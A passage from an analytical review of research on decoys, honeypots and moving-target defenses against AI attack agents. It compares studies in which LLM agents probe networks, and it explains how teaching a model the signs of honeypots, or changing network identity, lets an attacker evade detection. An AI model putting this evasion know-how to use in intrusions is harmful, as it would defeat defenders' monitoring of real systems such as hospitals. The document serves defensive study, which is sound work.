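However, randomness did help in their tests of a defense that adds noise to an image and then cleans it with a second model. Under attack, this defense classified 88% of images correctly with fresh noise each time, but only 67% with a single fixed pattern. Alternating between two fixed patterns raised this to 83%, and using three matched the result with fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues emphasize that most of the protection survived without randomness. But I think a loss of 21 percentage points is large, so a little variation clearly helped against an attacker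 who was still working out what to submit.

The argument about retries also assumes that trying again takes little effort and carries little risk. If the hospital isolates a machine the first time it sends a malicious file, the attacker doesn't get ten tries. A fixed detector is also vulnerable, because a file that gets past it once will get past it every time.

Rashid and Such, in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, tested four rotating detectors against two kinds of attack, using two collections of Android malware and one of Windows malware. In the first, the attacker queries the detector, trains four models to imitate it, disguises malware until it fools at least three of them, and then tries it on the real detector. In the second, the attacker works directly against the real detector without building models. It keeps adding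 features of harmless programs to the malware, or removing telltale ones where it can, until the detector lets it through.

| Malware collection | Imitation attacks, average evasion | Imitation attacks, highest evasion | Trial-and-error attack, average evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN (Android) | 56% | 96% | 72% |
| AndroZoo (Android) | 50% | 96% | 90% |
| SLEIPNIR (Windows) | 13% | 42% | 69% |

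The figures for imitation attacks include only disguised files that had already fooled the attacker's own models. The averages for trial and error also include three defenses that don't rotate. On the Windows files, the attacker could add features but not remove them, which probably explains the lower rates. Trial and error defeated most of the defenses within about 100 queries on the Android collections and 150 on the Windows one.

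One reason is that some of the rotating detectors barely rotated. One was supposed to choose among several models at random, but its optimizer always chose the same one. Another produced new models only when it was idle. A third, Morphence, replaced its models after a set number of queries, which Rashid and Such estimated by submitting the same file 10,000 times and watching for the answer to change. An attacker who knows that number can finish the attack before the models are replaced. With all three detectors, a disguised file that got through once got through on all 100 repeat attempts.

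The fourth, StratDef, did vary its answers. In the imitation attack on Windows malware, a file that had evaded it once did so again only 53% of the time on average. That is a real improvement, but retries undo much of it. If every such file had a 53% chance of evading StratDef on each attempt, three attempts would get it through about 90% of the time.

The deeper problem is that models trained on the same files to do the same job tend to learn similar signs of malware, so a disguise that fools one often fools the others. Suppose a detector picks one of five models at random for each file. The random choice makes no difference against a disguise that fools all five, and a disguise that fools four gets through 80% of the time on the first try and 96% within two tries. Using more models didn't reliably help in Rashid and Such's tests, but combining different types of model, such as neural networks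 and decision trees, seemed to.

One of the defenses tested for comparison makes better use of that variety by running every model on every file and raising an alarm if any model flags the file. In the five-model example, it would always catch the disguise that fools four models, without any randomness. It was among the hardest defenses to evade, but it raised many more false alarms than most of the others. Five models that each wrongly flag 1% of harmless files could together flag nearly 5%.

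StratDef raised fewer false alarms, so a hospital that can't check thousands of harmless files might still prefer it. The hospital would need to limit how often an attacker can retry. Rashid and Such suggest combining rotation with a system that stores past queries, which could detect someone submitting slightly altered copies of the same file. That won't stop an attacker who buys the same detector and practices on the purchased copy.

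## Whether AI attackers recognize decoys and avoid them

Decoys disrupt legitimate users much less than moving servers does, but they fail when an attacker recognizes them and stays away. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a paper on identifying the AI models behind attacks, notes that attack agents can recognize honeypots and avoid them. But recognizing and avoiding honeypots are separate abilities, and an attacker can have either without the other.

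An intruder might notice that the hospital's payroll server looks fake and connect anyway, because it loses nothing by looking. Another might suspect none of the decoys and still happen not to touch any. The model in Ghifiardi's test that exported the records without touching a decoy may have found a direct route. The tripwire calculation depends only on whether the attacker avoids decoys, since an attacker that recognizes a decoy and touches it anyway still sets off the alarm.

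### What decoys do to people

The best-known experiment on human attackers is the Tularosa study, described in *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021). Ferguson-Walter and colleagues recruited 130 professional red-teamers, who break into systems to test their security, and had them spend two days attacking copies of a simulated network. The copies were identical except that some had decoys, and the researchers told some people in each group that there might be deception. This two-by-two design separates the effect of decoys from the effect of suspecting them.

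Suspicion of deception can apparently slow a person down by itself. Red-teamers who knew that deception was possible made less progress and put in more effort, even when they couldn't reliably identify the decoys, according to the summary by Cordeiro and colleagues. Those who believed in the deception were more likely to express confusion and self-doubt. Cox (2025), in *Canaries in the Era of Generative AI*, quotes one who attacked a network without decoys and still blamed "successful deception" for failing to get in.

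Kahlhofer and colleagues tested judgment more narrowly with a questionnaire called Honeyquest. They showed file listings, web server logs and similar material to 47 people, a mix of professionals and hacking competition players. Participants marked the lines they would attack and the lines they thought were traps. Participants fell for the traps about 37% of the time, and when traps were present, they were about 22% less likely on average to find a real flaw.

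### Models that name a trap and take it

In *Honeyquest for LLMs*, Prinos, Brush and Denton (2026) gave the same questionnaire to 21 AI models. They work for Horizon3.ai, which published the results in its white paper *Hacking the Hackers*. The models made 10,962 decisions on 174 queries, or three per query from each model.

The models attacked decoys 78.5% of the time, more than twice as often as people did. They also found more of the real flaws, 77.6% compared with 44% for people. When a model identified a decoy in its written reasoning, it attacked anyway 73.4% of the time and avoided the decoy only 20% of the time.

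Models that identified more traps weren't noticeably better at avoiding them. Claude Opus 4.8 identified traps in 98% of its reasoning and took 73% of them, while Llama 4 Maverick identified them in only 10% and took 68%. Across all 21 models, the correlation between identifying traps and taking them was 0.08, or almost none. With so few models, though, only a correlation above about 0.43 would be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one.

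The AI models may have taken more bait because they marked more lines overall, not because they are more gullible. An attacker who marked every line would find 100% of the real flaws and take 100% of the bait. The models marked real flaws and bait at almost the same rate, and people marked real flaws only 7 percentage points more often than bait, so neither group was good at telling them apart. The white paper doesn't report how often the models marked harmless lines, which would show how much of the difference comes from a general willingness to attack.

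The 73% figure may also include some failures to recognize a trap. In one of the white paper's examples, Kimi K2.5 correctly called two lines decoys, then attacked a third without recognizing that it was also planted. Another example is a much clearer case of a model suspecting a trap and going ahead. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that an absurdly old server version was "possibly a honeypot banner, but worth probing".

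Some evidence suggests that newer models take less bait. Claude Opus 4.6 took 92% of the bait, Opus 4.7 took 77% and Opus 4.8 took 73%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took 72%, compared with 82% for GPT-5.4. But Kimi K2.5 took 92%, while its predecessor, K2 Thinking, took 61%, which was the lowest rate of any model in the study but still well above the human average.

### Answers without consequences

In the questionnaire, an attacker loses nothing by marking something as a trap. Suppose an agent finds a password that it thinks is 80% likely to be fake. If using a fake password has no consequences, the agent should try it, because it has a 20% chance of getting in. But if using a fake password ends the intrusion, and the agent has another route with a 50% chance of success, trying the password would be a serious mistake. The agent could recognize the trap equally well in both situations and make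 opposite choices.

So models' failure to avoid decoys they recognize may partly be a sensible response to a test without alarms. The security blogger hrbrmstr (2026), in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, points out other limits. Each model received one fixed prompt and answered in a single turn, with no tools and no memory of earlier steps. The questions also covered only the search for a way in, so the answers give little evidence of how an agent behaves once it controls a machine and has something to lose.

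Live tests avoid some of these limits. Tracebit, a company that sells decoys for cloud accounts, gave ten models low-privilege access to a real Amazon cloud environment. Brucato (2026), in *Webinar*, reports that across 951 runs, the models that gained administrator privileges took 14 minutes on average. In 95.9% of the runs that gained those privileges, the model touched a decoy before its first critical action, with a median warning of eight minutes.

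These agents still touched the decoys while working through a network, which supports the questionnaire's main finding. But the alarms didn't stop them, so touching a decoy still had no consequences for them. Tracebit also designed the decoys and the environment, and it has an obvious interest in the result.

In November, Tracebit repeated the exercise with a version of the ARTEX attack framework. *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* reports that agents touched a decoy in all 59 runs. With that few runs, the true rate of avoidance could still be as high as about 5%. The median time to the first touch was under five minutes for five of the six models. For GPT-6 Astra, the median was more than twelve and a half minutes, but it may have been more careful or just slower to explore.

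*AgentLSD* (2026) describes a test in which three models tried to solve security challenges that contained fake routes and honeytokens. A model counted as taking the bait if it sent at least one request to a decoy.

| Model | Runs in which it took the bait | Solved after taking the bait | Solved without taking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 57% | 87% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 47% | 28% | 65% |
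| Gemma-4 31B | 39% | 70% | 92% |

DeepSeek-V4 touched decoys most often but was hardly hindered by them. GPT-OSS spent a median of about 14 steps on decoy routes, compared with about 4 for each other model. A manual reading of the transcripts suggested that Gemma and DeepSeek often recognized the deception, and both briefly reasoned more when they reached a decoy. *AgentLSD* concludes that leaving a decoy quickly protects an agent more than never touching one.

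That conclusion holds for a decoy meant to waste the attacker's time. If the decoy is a tripwire, DeepSeek has already set it off by the time it leaves, and leaving quickly only reduces what the defender can learn afterward. The table also can't show that the decoys caused GPT-OSS's failures. A hard challenge may make an agent more likely both to fail and to run into a decoy, because an agent that is stuck tries more paths.

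### Attackers who know the signs

None of these models had been taught to spot particular decoys. In their September 2026 study, Cordeiro and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker is taught to do so. They built Rouxii, a framework in which a language model chooses from a fixed set of tools, looks at the results and decides whether each machine is real. They ran it with three models on eleven network setups, over twelve rounds, and collected 1,544 attack reports, including some from two existing attack tools.

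The comparison tested models with an ordinary prompt and with the same prompt plus an explanation of the known signs of certain honeypots and a rule for applying them. Everything else was the same. The models correctly identified 19% of the honeypots with the ordinary prompt and 97% with the added explanation. The increase was largest for honeypots that imitate industrial equipment, from 11% to 97%. The models wrongly called the real service fake only 0.7% of the time. The two existing attack tools, which also lacked the explanation, did about as badly as the models with the ordinary prompt.

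Both groups encountered the telltale evidence at nearly the same rate, but the untaught models didn't interpret it as a sign of deception. This is worrying for defenders because an attacker can add a few paragraphs to a prompt far more easily than it can train a better model.

Suppose an attacker is choosing among 100 machines, 20 of them honeypots. At the rates Cordeiro and colleagues measured, an attacker that hadn't been taught to recognize honeypots would discard about 4 of them, so roughly one in six of the remaining machines would still be a honeypot. An attacker that had been taught would discard at least 19 honeypots and probably no more than one real machine. Fewer than one in a hundred of the machines it kept would be honeypots.

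However, a 97% identification rate doesn't mean that the attacker would avoid 97% of the alarms, because Rouxii's models reached their verdicts only after probing each machine over the network. Inside a hospital, the probe itself should raise an alarm, so the administrators could already know about the attacker by the time the attacker knows the payroll server is fake. On the open internet, the defender learns very little from one more probe because automated scans hit every machine all day.

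The honeypots in the experiment also came from well-known free projects, and the prompt explained the signs of those same projects. The result shows that models can apply a list of signs almost perfectly, which matters because such lists exist, but the experiment didn't test whether models could work out the signs of a decoy that nobody had described.

This difference helps explain why Rouxii could identify nearly every honeypot while Tracebit's decoys caught nearly every successful intruder. A fake industrial controller has to imitate a complicated machine, and a mismatch in any one response can expose it. Tracebit instead plants worthless secrets in the cloud provider's real storage service. According to Tracebit, reading a secret raises the alarm, so an attacker that wants to avoid the alarm can judge the decoy only by its name and surroundings.

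AI attackers can sometimes recognize a decoy from its surroundings alone, though. Tracebit concedes that AI can sift through large amounts of data to find and avoid old decoys that don't match the rest of the environment. The company calls offensive AI agents an existential threat to its business.

*Hacking the Hackers* advises defenders to make bait obvious and plant it everywhere, because models took conspicuous fake credentials and keys 83–100% of the time. This advice is reasonable against the attackers Prinos and colleagues tested, but conspicuous bait would probably fail first against an attacker that has a list of signs that mark decoys and a reason to avoid alarms. The hospital can hedge by planting a few obvious decoys to catch careless intruders and some plausible ones to catch the rest.

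### Why neglected honeypots help attackers

Security researchers use "fingerprint" to mean a detail that reveals a particular type of honeypot. Once someone publishes a fingerprint, the honeypot's maintainers can change that detail, and researchers start looking for another. Cordeiro and colleagues call this the fingerprint-and-patch cycle. The contest is uneven because a published fingerprint keeps working against any honeypot whose operator hasn't installed the patch.

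Many operators don't install the patches. Cordeiro and colleagues cite an internet-wide study that found 7,605 honeypots of nine types, of which 27% (about 2,000) had gone without an update for at least 31 months. If the hospital set up a honeypot three years ago and hasn't updated it, an attacker can use three years of published research against it, and a language model can apply all of that research at once.

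Honeypots are also unusually easy to neglect. Employees complain quickly when a real payroll server breaks, but nobody uses a fake one, so nobody notices when it starts to look out of date. An old honeypot that never raises an alarm looks the same to its owner as one that no intruder has visited.

Even fully updated honeypots can be detected if their owners keep the default settings. *SoK* (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) reviews one study that found more than 19,000 honeypots using just 20 signatures. Other work in the review shows that changing the defaults makes honeypots significantly harder to detect. This fix takes little effort and works best when each defender makes different changes.

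Defenders have tried using language models to make simulated machines more convincing. Bridges and colleagues think this can help, but that an intelligent adversary will still recognize the simulations because of their fundamental limits. Defenders can instead use a real machine as the decoy, which behaves correctly but takes more work to run. An intruder who gains control of it may also be able to use it to attack others.

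Simulated honeypots can carry risks too. Cordeiro and colleagues showed that an attacker who recognizes certain honeypots can disable one type without triggering a monitoring alert and make another type report false information. They reported the flaws to the maintainers before publishing.

### What an attacker loses by being careful

Avoiding decoys isn't free for the attacker, because some of the machines it avoids will be real. Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, turn this into a decision problem. Their attacker has a limited budget for running its language model and has to choose among 20 vulnerable machines, 8 of them honeypots. It discards the most suspicious machines and ranks the others by this score:

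value of entering = b × V − (1 − b) × P

Here b is how genuine the machine looks, from 0 to 1, V is the severity of its flaw on the same scale, and P is the penalty for entering a honeypot, which Xie and colleagues set at 0.438. Suppose one machine has a severe flaw (V = 0.9) but looks slightly suspicious (b = 0.6), and another has a milder flaw (V = 0.5) but looks convincing (b = 0.9). Their scores are about 0.36 and 0.41, so the attacker enters the second machine despite its milder flaw. The attacker also lowers a machine's score for the budget it has already spent there, and lowers it further when it is spending too fast. After entering, it checks again and leaves if the machine now looks fake.

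Xie and colleagues found that agents using this policy could allocate their budgets effectively and compromise genuine machines in the mixed pool. Their attacker weighs its suspicions before acting, which the questionnaire did not require. But every honeypot in the pool had a network restriction that no genuine machine had, and the attacker's second check tested for it. A well-run hospital might put the same restriction on its real servers, which would then look fake to this attacker.

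The penalty also covers only wasted effort, because the defenders in this model never respond. If entering a honeypot could end the whole intrusion, P should be much larger. With P = 0.438, a machine with a severe flaw has a positive score when b is above about 0.33, which is lower than the 0.5 already required by the initial screening. With P = 5, b would have to be above about 0.85. The attacker would then skip any machine it found even mildly suspicious, including many real ones. A defender who responds to alarms can therefore benefit from decoys that the attacker never touches.

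Something like this may have happened in Tracebit's June tests, which included conditions modeled on Tularosa. Based on 599 scored runs, Tracebit reports that the share ending in full compromise fell from 20% to 3% when the prompt told agents that there might be deception. According to hrbrmstr, Prinos and colleagues acknowledge that this seems to conflict with their own findings and want follow-up work to explain it. Both results can be true, because Honeyquest measured how often a model chose bait, while Tracebit measured how often an agent completed its attack. A warned agent could touch some decoys and still leave real targets alone.

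Defenders can't use the warning directly because, as Cox (2026) points out in *Context bombs*, they don't write the attacker's prompt. But they do write many of the documents an intruder will read. In October, Tracebit tested a fake security report that described real targets as decoys. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) gives results for four of the seven models. These four reached at least one objective in 39 of 40 runs without the report and in 2 of 40 with it. Some agents given the report stopped early, leaving targets they could have exploited.

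Here the agents failed because they were willing to avoid decoys. An attacker who has heard of the trick can tell its agents to ignore such reports, but they will then also ignore any genuine list of decoys they find. Tracebit also says it has found more capable models harder to deceive, so the result for these four models may not hold for future models.

OpenAI similarly argued at the Black Hat security conference, in remarks quoted by Tracebit, that honeytokens force an agent to slow down when it can't tell whether a stolen credential will work or raise an alarm. This resembles what happened to the human red-teamers in Tularosa, although a model may hesitate for different reasons. The effect should disappear once an agent can reliably distinguish honeytokens from real credentials.

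### Alarms that count and decoys nobody has seen

To find out whether capable agents avoid decoys when they have a reason to, researchers would need a live network where touching a decoy has consequences. An alarm could end the run, or cut off the stolen account and force the agent to find another way in. The agents would have to know about these consequences in advance to have a reason to be careful. Experiments with people have used such penalties. In *Decoys in Cybersecurity* (2021), participants tried to steal files from a network of 40 computers and were told in their instructions that they would be penalized for exploiting a fake one.

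The decoys should also be new to the attacker. If they appear in the models' training data, or the prompt lists their signs, the test measures how well an agent applies existing knowledge, as Rouxii did. Researchers could create new decoys for each test and keep the designs private until the test ended. They could also use a system that creates decoys during an attack. *Say Shibboleth* describes one, AgentSnare, which adds fake files and services based on what the agent has already done.

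Tularosa's design, in which decoys are present or absent and a warning is given or withheld, would work well. For each decoy, researchers should record whether the agent suspected it before contact and whether it then made contact. They should also count the real targets each agent passed over. With about 75 runs in each group, they could probably distinguish an agent that touches a decoy in 95% of runs from one that does so in 80%. Tracebit's 951 runs show that an experiment of this size is practical.

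If agents kept touching new decoys even when an alarm would end the attack, the hospital could rely on tripwires without worrying much about how clever the intruder was. If agents learned to avoid decoys but also skipped many real servers, these decoys would still protect the hospital, though its administrators might never receive an alarm. The bad result for the hospital would be an agent that avoided new decoys and attacked the real servers beside them.

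## Whether decoys keep the real target safe

An agent can set off every alarm on the hospital's network and still steal the patient records. To test whether decoys prevent this, researchers have placed them around real systems with exploitable flaws, let AI agents attack, and counted how often the agents compromised the real target. The results range from no protection to dozens of attempts without a successful attack.

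### Static decoys worked on older agents

Static decoys, which the defender sets up in advance and leaves alone during an attack, did well at first. In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025) used eleven deliberately flawed practice machines like those in hacking competitions. They planted ten pieces of misleading text on each machine. Some of the text said that the machine had no vulnerabilities, and some listed famous flaws that it didn't have. PentestGPT, a penetration-testing framework running on the 2024 model GPT-4o, attacked each machine three times with the planted text and three times without it.

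The agent never broke into a machine that had the plants, or even found the way in. But it also never broke into four of the eleven machines when they were undefended. On the other seven, it exploited the first entry point in 14 of 21 undefended runs. The plants clearly helped, though this agent was easy to distract because it worked from a running summary of what it had learned, which soon filled with false leads.

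Ayzenshteyn and colleagues also tried forewarning the agent by describing the defenses in its instructions. The share of plants that worked on it fell from 84% to 1%, but it also rejected 94% of harmless text as a trap, so it could hardly attack anything. A majority vote among several detectors did better, rejecting 25% of harmless text while 14% of plants still worked. Even at 14%, an agent that meets ten plants has a 78% chance of falling for at least one. A model that was better at telling traps from harmless text wouldn't face such a harsh trade-off. The forewarned models that Cordeiro and colleagues tested a year later almost never mistook a real service for a fake one, although their task was easier because the honeypots were known ones.

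In *Perry* (Singer, Saquib and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attacked an emulated network and stole data in 2 of 10 runs without decoys and in 0 of 10 with each of three decoy strategies. These numbers are too small to show much. Even with the three strategies pooled, a split as lopsided as 2 of 10 against 0 of 30 would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The model also directed about 90% of its commands at decoys, which is more telling.

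Singer and colleagues also ran scripted attackers, which follow a fixed plan without a language model. Static decoys delayed them but rarely stopped them, because they were fast enough to try every route. Defenses that reacted to the intruder could stop them. In a replica of the network of Equifax, a credit agency that attackers breached in 2017, one script achieved 86% of its goals against ten honeypots and 50 fake credentials. When the defender also installed software to detect contact with the decoys, the script achieved only 3%. One set of decoys slowed an ordinary script by 49%, but slowed a script that already knew some of the network's layout by only about 2.5%.

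By 2026, static decoys had largely stopped working as a distraction. *AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer models against 13 decoys, adapted mostly from the 2025 paper *Cloak, Honey, Trap*. The models exploited exactly as many flaws with the decoys as without them. Eight decoys got no visible reaction, and the other five each used up one or two of the agent's actions. One decoy was a false claim that the machine had a user named "LLM" with a weak password. In the 2025 paper, an agent responded to it with a long password-guessing attack. The 2026 agent checked the machine's list of users, found no such name and moved on.

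### A fake computer that grows as the agent explores

AgentSnare, the system that Wang, Zhao and colleagues built, creates its decoys during the attack. A program in front of the real web application passes requests through unchanged but adds hints to the responses, such as comments in a page's source code. The hints point to a maintenance login that needs no password and leads to a fake computer.

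Whenever the agent asks for something that doesn't yet exist on the fake computer, a language model invents it. Suppose the agent opens a settings file. The model proposes contents that fit what the agent has been looking for, such as the address of an internal database and an account that can log in to it. Ordinary code checks that these contents have the right format, don't contradict anything the agent has already seen and reveal no real secrets. If they pass, the code adds the file, the database and the account to a ledger of facts. If they fail, the agent gets an error message that adds no new facts.

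If the agent opens the same file again twenty commands later, the code returns the contents stored in the ledger instead of calling the model, so they stay the same. Files the agent deletes stay deleted. The code also limits what the model can invent next, so a settings file can reveal a password but not an unrelated way to take over the machine. This consistency matters because agents abandoned the static plants as soon as a quick check failed.

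Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested the system on 15 known critical flaws in real web applications, drawn from the CVE-Bench collection. CVE-Bench's automatic grader checks whether an exploit worked. Four models attacked each application three times, with up to 200 tool calls per attempt. In the table, a flaw counts as exploited if any of the three attempts succeeded.

| Attacker | No defense | Static decoys | Cowrie | HoneyLLMd | AgentSnare |
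|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 of 15 | 13 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 11 of 15 | 11 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 of 15 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M3 | 2 of 15 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 29 of 60 | 29 | 19 | 13 | 0 |

Cowrie is a popular free honeypot with a fixed set of fake files, and HoneyLLMd uses a language model to adapt its replies. Both used the same hints and the same kind of login as AgentSnare, so the differences in results come from what the agents found after logging in. Without a defense, two attackers accounted for 24 of the 29 exploited flaws, so most of the evidence that AgentSnare protects the real target comes from them.

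The agents could reach the real application throughout and kept sending it some of their requests, but about half of their tool calls went to the decoy, a fake computer. Of their 724 claims to have completed the attack, 648 (90%) rested on evidence from the decoy.

### A small model against much larger ones

Qwen3-4B, the model that invented the decoys, has only 4 billion parameters and is far less capable than the models it deceived. To train it, Wang, Zhao and colleagues had a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, play both sides in simulated attacks. The simulated defender proposed three decoys for each of the attacker's moves, and the system kept the one that most often led the attacker to continue exploring. Qwen3-4B then learned from nearly 25,000 of these choices, so the defender needed the larger model only for training and not during the attack.

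Another test separated the effects of the training and the ledger. The attacker, MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, exploited 6 of the 15 flaws when they were undefended.

| Source of the decoys | Flaws exploited |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna without the ledger | 4 of 15 |
| Untrained Qwen3-4B with the ledger | 3 of 15 |
| GPT-6 Luna with the ledger | 1 of 15 |
| Trained Qwen3-4B with the ledger (AgentSnare) | 0 of 15 |

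GPT-6 Luna is a stronger general-purpose model, but without the ledger it did worse than even the untrained small model did with the ledger. Differences of one or two flaws could easily be luck. Still, the results suggest that keeping the decoy's details consistent matters at least as much as the capability of the model generating them. This helps a weak defender, because ordinary code can keep those details consistent however capable the attacker is.

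Wang, Zhao and colleagues also tested AgentSnare against a forewarned attacker, Rouxii, the framework that Cordeiro and colleagues built to recognize honeypots. Running on GPT-5.4, Rouxii exploited 3 of the 15 flaws when there was no defense, 1 against HoneyLLMd and 0 against AgentSnare. It directed about 40% of its calls at AgentSnare's decoy, slightly more than GPT-5.4 did without the warning. But a smaller share of its claims rested on decoy evidence, 78% compared with 97% for the unwarned agent.

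I would treat the drop from 3 to 0 as weak evidence, since a change that small could be chance. Rouxii's best results also came from lists of signs that identify well-known honeypots, and nobody had yet published such a list for AgentSnare. An attacker that had studied AgentSnare would be a harder test, because it might have learned, for example, that a maintenance login with no password is nearly always a trap.

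### Sending the attacker to a copy

AgentSnare protects the real application only while the agent prefers the decoy. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh et al.) describes a defense that doesn't depend on that preference. Once the defender identifies a visitor as an attacker, a router sends all the visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application. The copy has its own storage and a fake secret in place of the real one. If the attacker later finds a working exploit, it affects only the copy.

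Before any attack, one AI agent reads the application's source code and lists up to ten places where an attack is likely. A second agent uses the list to plan fake pages, fake services and honeytokens. The router is a fixed program that treats a visitor as suspect after, say, five requests for missing pages within twenty requests. It permanently marks the visitor as a confirmed attacker if they use a honeytoken, open a decoy or send something that looks like an attack to one of the listed places.

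Roh and colleagues tested this defense against Claude Opus 4.8 and ARTEX, the framework that criminals and spies have used in real intrusions. ARTEX ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The tests covered all 40 critical tasks in CVE-Bench and 20 new tasks that had not been used in designing the defense.

| Attacker and tasks | Real target compromised, no defense | Real target compromised, with the defense | Exploit worked on the copy |
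|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, CVE-Bench | 26 of 40 | 5 of 40 | Not recorded |
| ARTEX, CVE-Bench | 20 of 40 | 0 of 40 (31 valid runs) | 14 of 40 |
| ARTEX, new tasks | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

The last column shows that ARTEX could often still exploit the flaws. The defense protected the real application by diverting the exploits to decoys. On the CVE-Bench tasks, the router typically confirmed ARTEX after six requests, or 27 seconds. Nine of the 40 runs were invalid, mostly because the agent had used a prohibited web tool. None of the invalid runs that reached the attack stage compromised the real target either.

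Claude Opus 4.8 got through the defense five times, even though the designers had tuned the decoys by observing that model on the same tasks. A version with more router rules and a model that added decoys during the attack cut this to one. It isn't clear why Opus did better than ARTEX, since the two differed in their instructions and tools as well as their models. Perhaps a stronger attacker makes fewer suspicious requests before the one that works. The defense can't protect the real application until the router confirms the attacker, so an exploit that works on the first try, in a place the planner didn't expect, would beat it.

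Claude Opus 4.8 planned the decoys, so the defender was as capable as one of its attackers and probably more capable than the other. The result therefore doesn't show a weak defender holding off a stronger attacker. The defender also had the source code. The hospital could pay for a frontier model to plan its decoys, since planning happens only once per application, but it may not have the source code of the database software it bought. Roh and colleagues didn't test decoys planned without source code.

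They also didn't compare the copy with blocking everyone the router confirmed as an attacker. Blocking might have protected the real application just as well, as removing the leaked key did in Ghifiardi's experiment. The copy's likely advantage is that an attacker may keep working on it for hours, whereas a blocked attacker learns at once that it needs a new approach.

Mistakes are worse with a copy, however. If the router wrongly confirmed a nurse, she would keep entering notes into a fake database, and the router would never send her back. In 117 runs, it never confirmed the harmless program that Roh and colleagues used to imitate ordinary visitors. But that program only followed links, whereas hospital staff log in, search and upload files all day.

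### Why AgentTrap helped so little

A third system, *AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026), had much weaker results. The researchers set up a web application with one real SQL injection flaw and put a decoy beside it that adapted its replies to the agent's behavior. They tested eight penetration-testing frameworks, each with two models and three runs per model. The agents exploited the real flaw in 46 of 48 runs without a defense (95.8%) and in 38 of 48 with AgentTrap (79.2%).

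The decoy was mainly designed to strike back. If an agent kept probing it, the decoy eventually pretended to require an API key, the password an agent uses to access its language model. Agents handed over their keys in 9 runs, all using the CAI or PentestAgent framework. These two frameworks also account for six of the eight successes that the attackers lost. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, agents using them gave up the key in all six runs and never exploited the real flaw. With the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Pro, they gave it up in three of six runs but still exploited the flaw in five.

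| Model | Exploited the real flaw, no defense | With AgentTrap |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 | 17 of 18 | 16 of 18 |

The stronger models lost less, as skeptics of decoys would predict. The samples are small, and the Claude models ran in different frameworks from the DeepSeek ones, which may explain some of the difference. But Wang, Yu and Sun found that the Claude models identified the request for a key as an attempt to steal it and refused.

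The real flaw in the AgentTrap tests was also easy to exploit. Agents exploited it in nearly every undefended run, so they could spend some time on a decoy and still come back to it. The flaws in the AgentSnare tests were harder. Even with three attempts, agents exploited fewer than half of them when undefended, so a distraction was more likely to turn a success into a failure. AgentTrap left the real flaw open beside the decoy, so an agent could pursue both.

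### What could break the zeros

AgentSnare and the router each reduced successful attacks to zero in at least one test, but real attackers have options that the attackers in these experiments lacked.

Real attackers can keep going for longer than those in AgentSnare's tests, which had 200 tool calls per attempt and spent about half of them on the decoy. Those lost calls probably don't fully explain why no exploit succeeded, because Claude Opus 4.6 had exploited 13 of 15 flaws when there was no defense and should still have managed some of them with half the calls. The decoy apparently also misled the agents about where the way in was. But an attacker with 2,000 calls has far more chances to exhaust the decoy and return to the real application. The 200-call tests don't show whether AgentSnare would stop such an attacker or only delay it.

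A real attacker also eventually finds out whether the attack worked. In the AgentSnare tests, agents claimed success about four times per run on average, nearly always based on fake evidence. A criminal who tries to sell the hospital's records will discover that they are fake and can send the agent back with a warning. Agents sometimes get this kind of feedback during an attack, but they don't always learn much from it. In one of Roh and colleagues' runs, ARTEX concluded that an administrator's password was a decoy because the login failed, but then reported a fake secret key from the same file as genuine.

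The router's protection doesn't depend on what the attacker believes. Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted a fake secret in 80 runs with decoys, but its successes fell sharply. ARTEX didn't stop early either. On the new tasks, it typically kept sending requests for almost 25 minutes after the router confirmed it.

The router depends instead on recognizing the same attacker from one request to the next. This was easy in the experiments because all of the attacker's traffic came through an entrance that only the attacker used. On the open internet, the router would have to identify attackers by something like a network address or a login session. It would treat an attacker who changed these as a new visitor, and the Hugging Face intruders could change them with their many machines.

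Changing identity wouldn't always defeat the router, because an attack on a place the planner had listed should go to the copy even if it is the visitor's first request. But the planner had identified the part of the application that contained the real flaw in only 22 of its 39 CVE-Bench plans. In the other 17, the router protected the application only if the attacker first touched a decoy or attacked a listed place, and then kept the same identity. An attacker that used a new address for every attempt could get its exploit through to the real application.

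Ghifiardi ran a small test with a team of five attacking agents that had separate identities. The system cut off three of them within a minute of offering them a fake key, but the other two kept their access. None of the five stole any records, partly because they kept requesting an address that didn't exist. More capable agents would probably have corrected the mistake.

Even without these options, zero successes in a few dozen runs doesn't show that the true success rate is close to zero. Roh and colleagues had valid defended runs for 30 tasks that ARTEX had compromised without the defense, and all 30 defended attacks failed. If each defended attack had a true chance p of success, all 30 would fail with probability (1 − p)^30. At p = 11.6%, that probability is 2.5%, the usual cutoff for a two-sided 95% interval, so the data can't rule out a success rate that high. At p = 5%, all 30 would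 fail about 21% of the time.

A hospital that faced ten independent attacks, each with an 11.6% chance of success, would have a 71% chance of at least one breach. Researchers would need about 370 runs without a successful attack to bring the upper limit below 1%. AgentSnare's result of zero successes is no stronger, because only 29 of its 60 pairs of attacker and flaw were exploitable in the first place, which gives an upper limit of 11.9%. These limits also apply only to the attackers and flaws tested, so they may not hold for next year's models.

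### Why the questionnaire found no diversion

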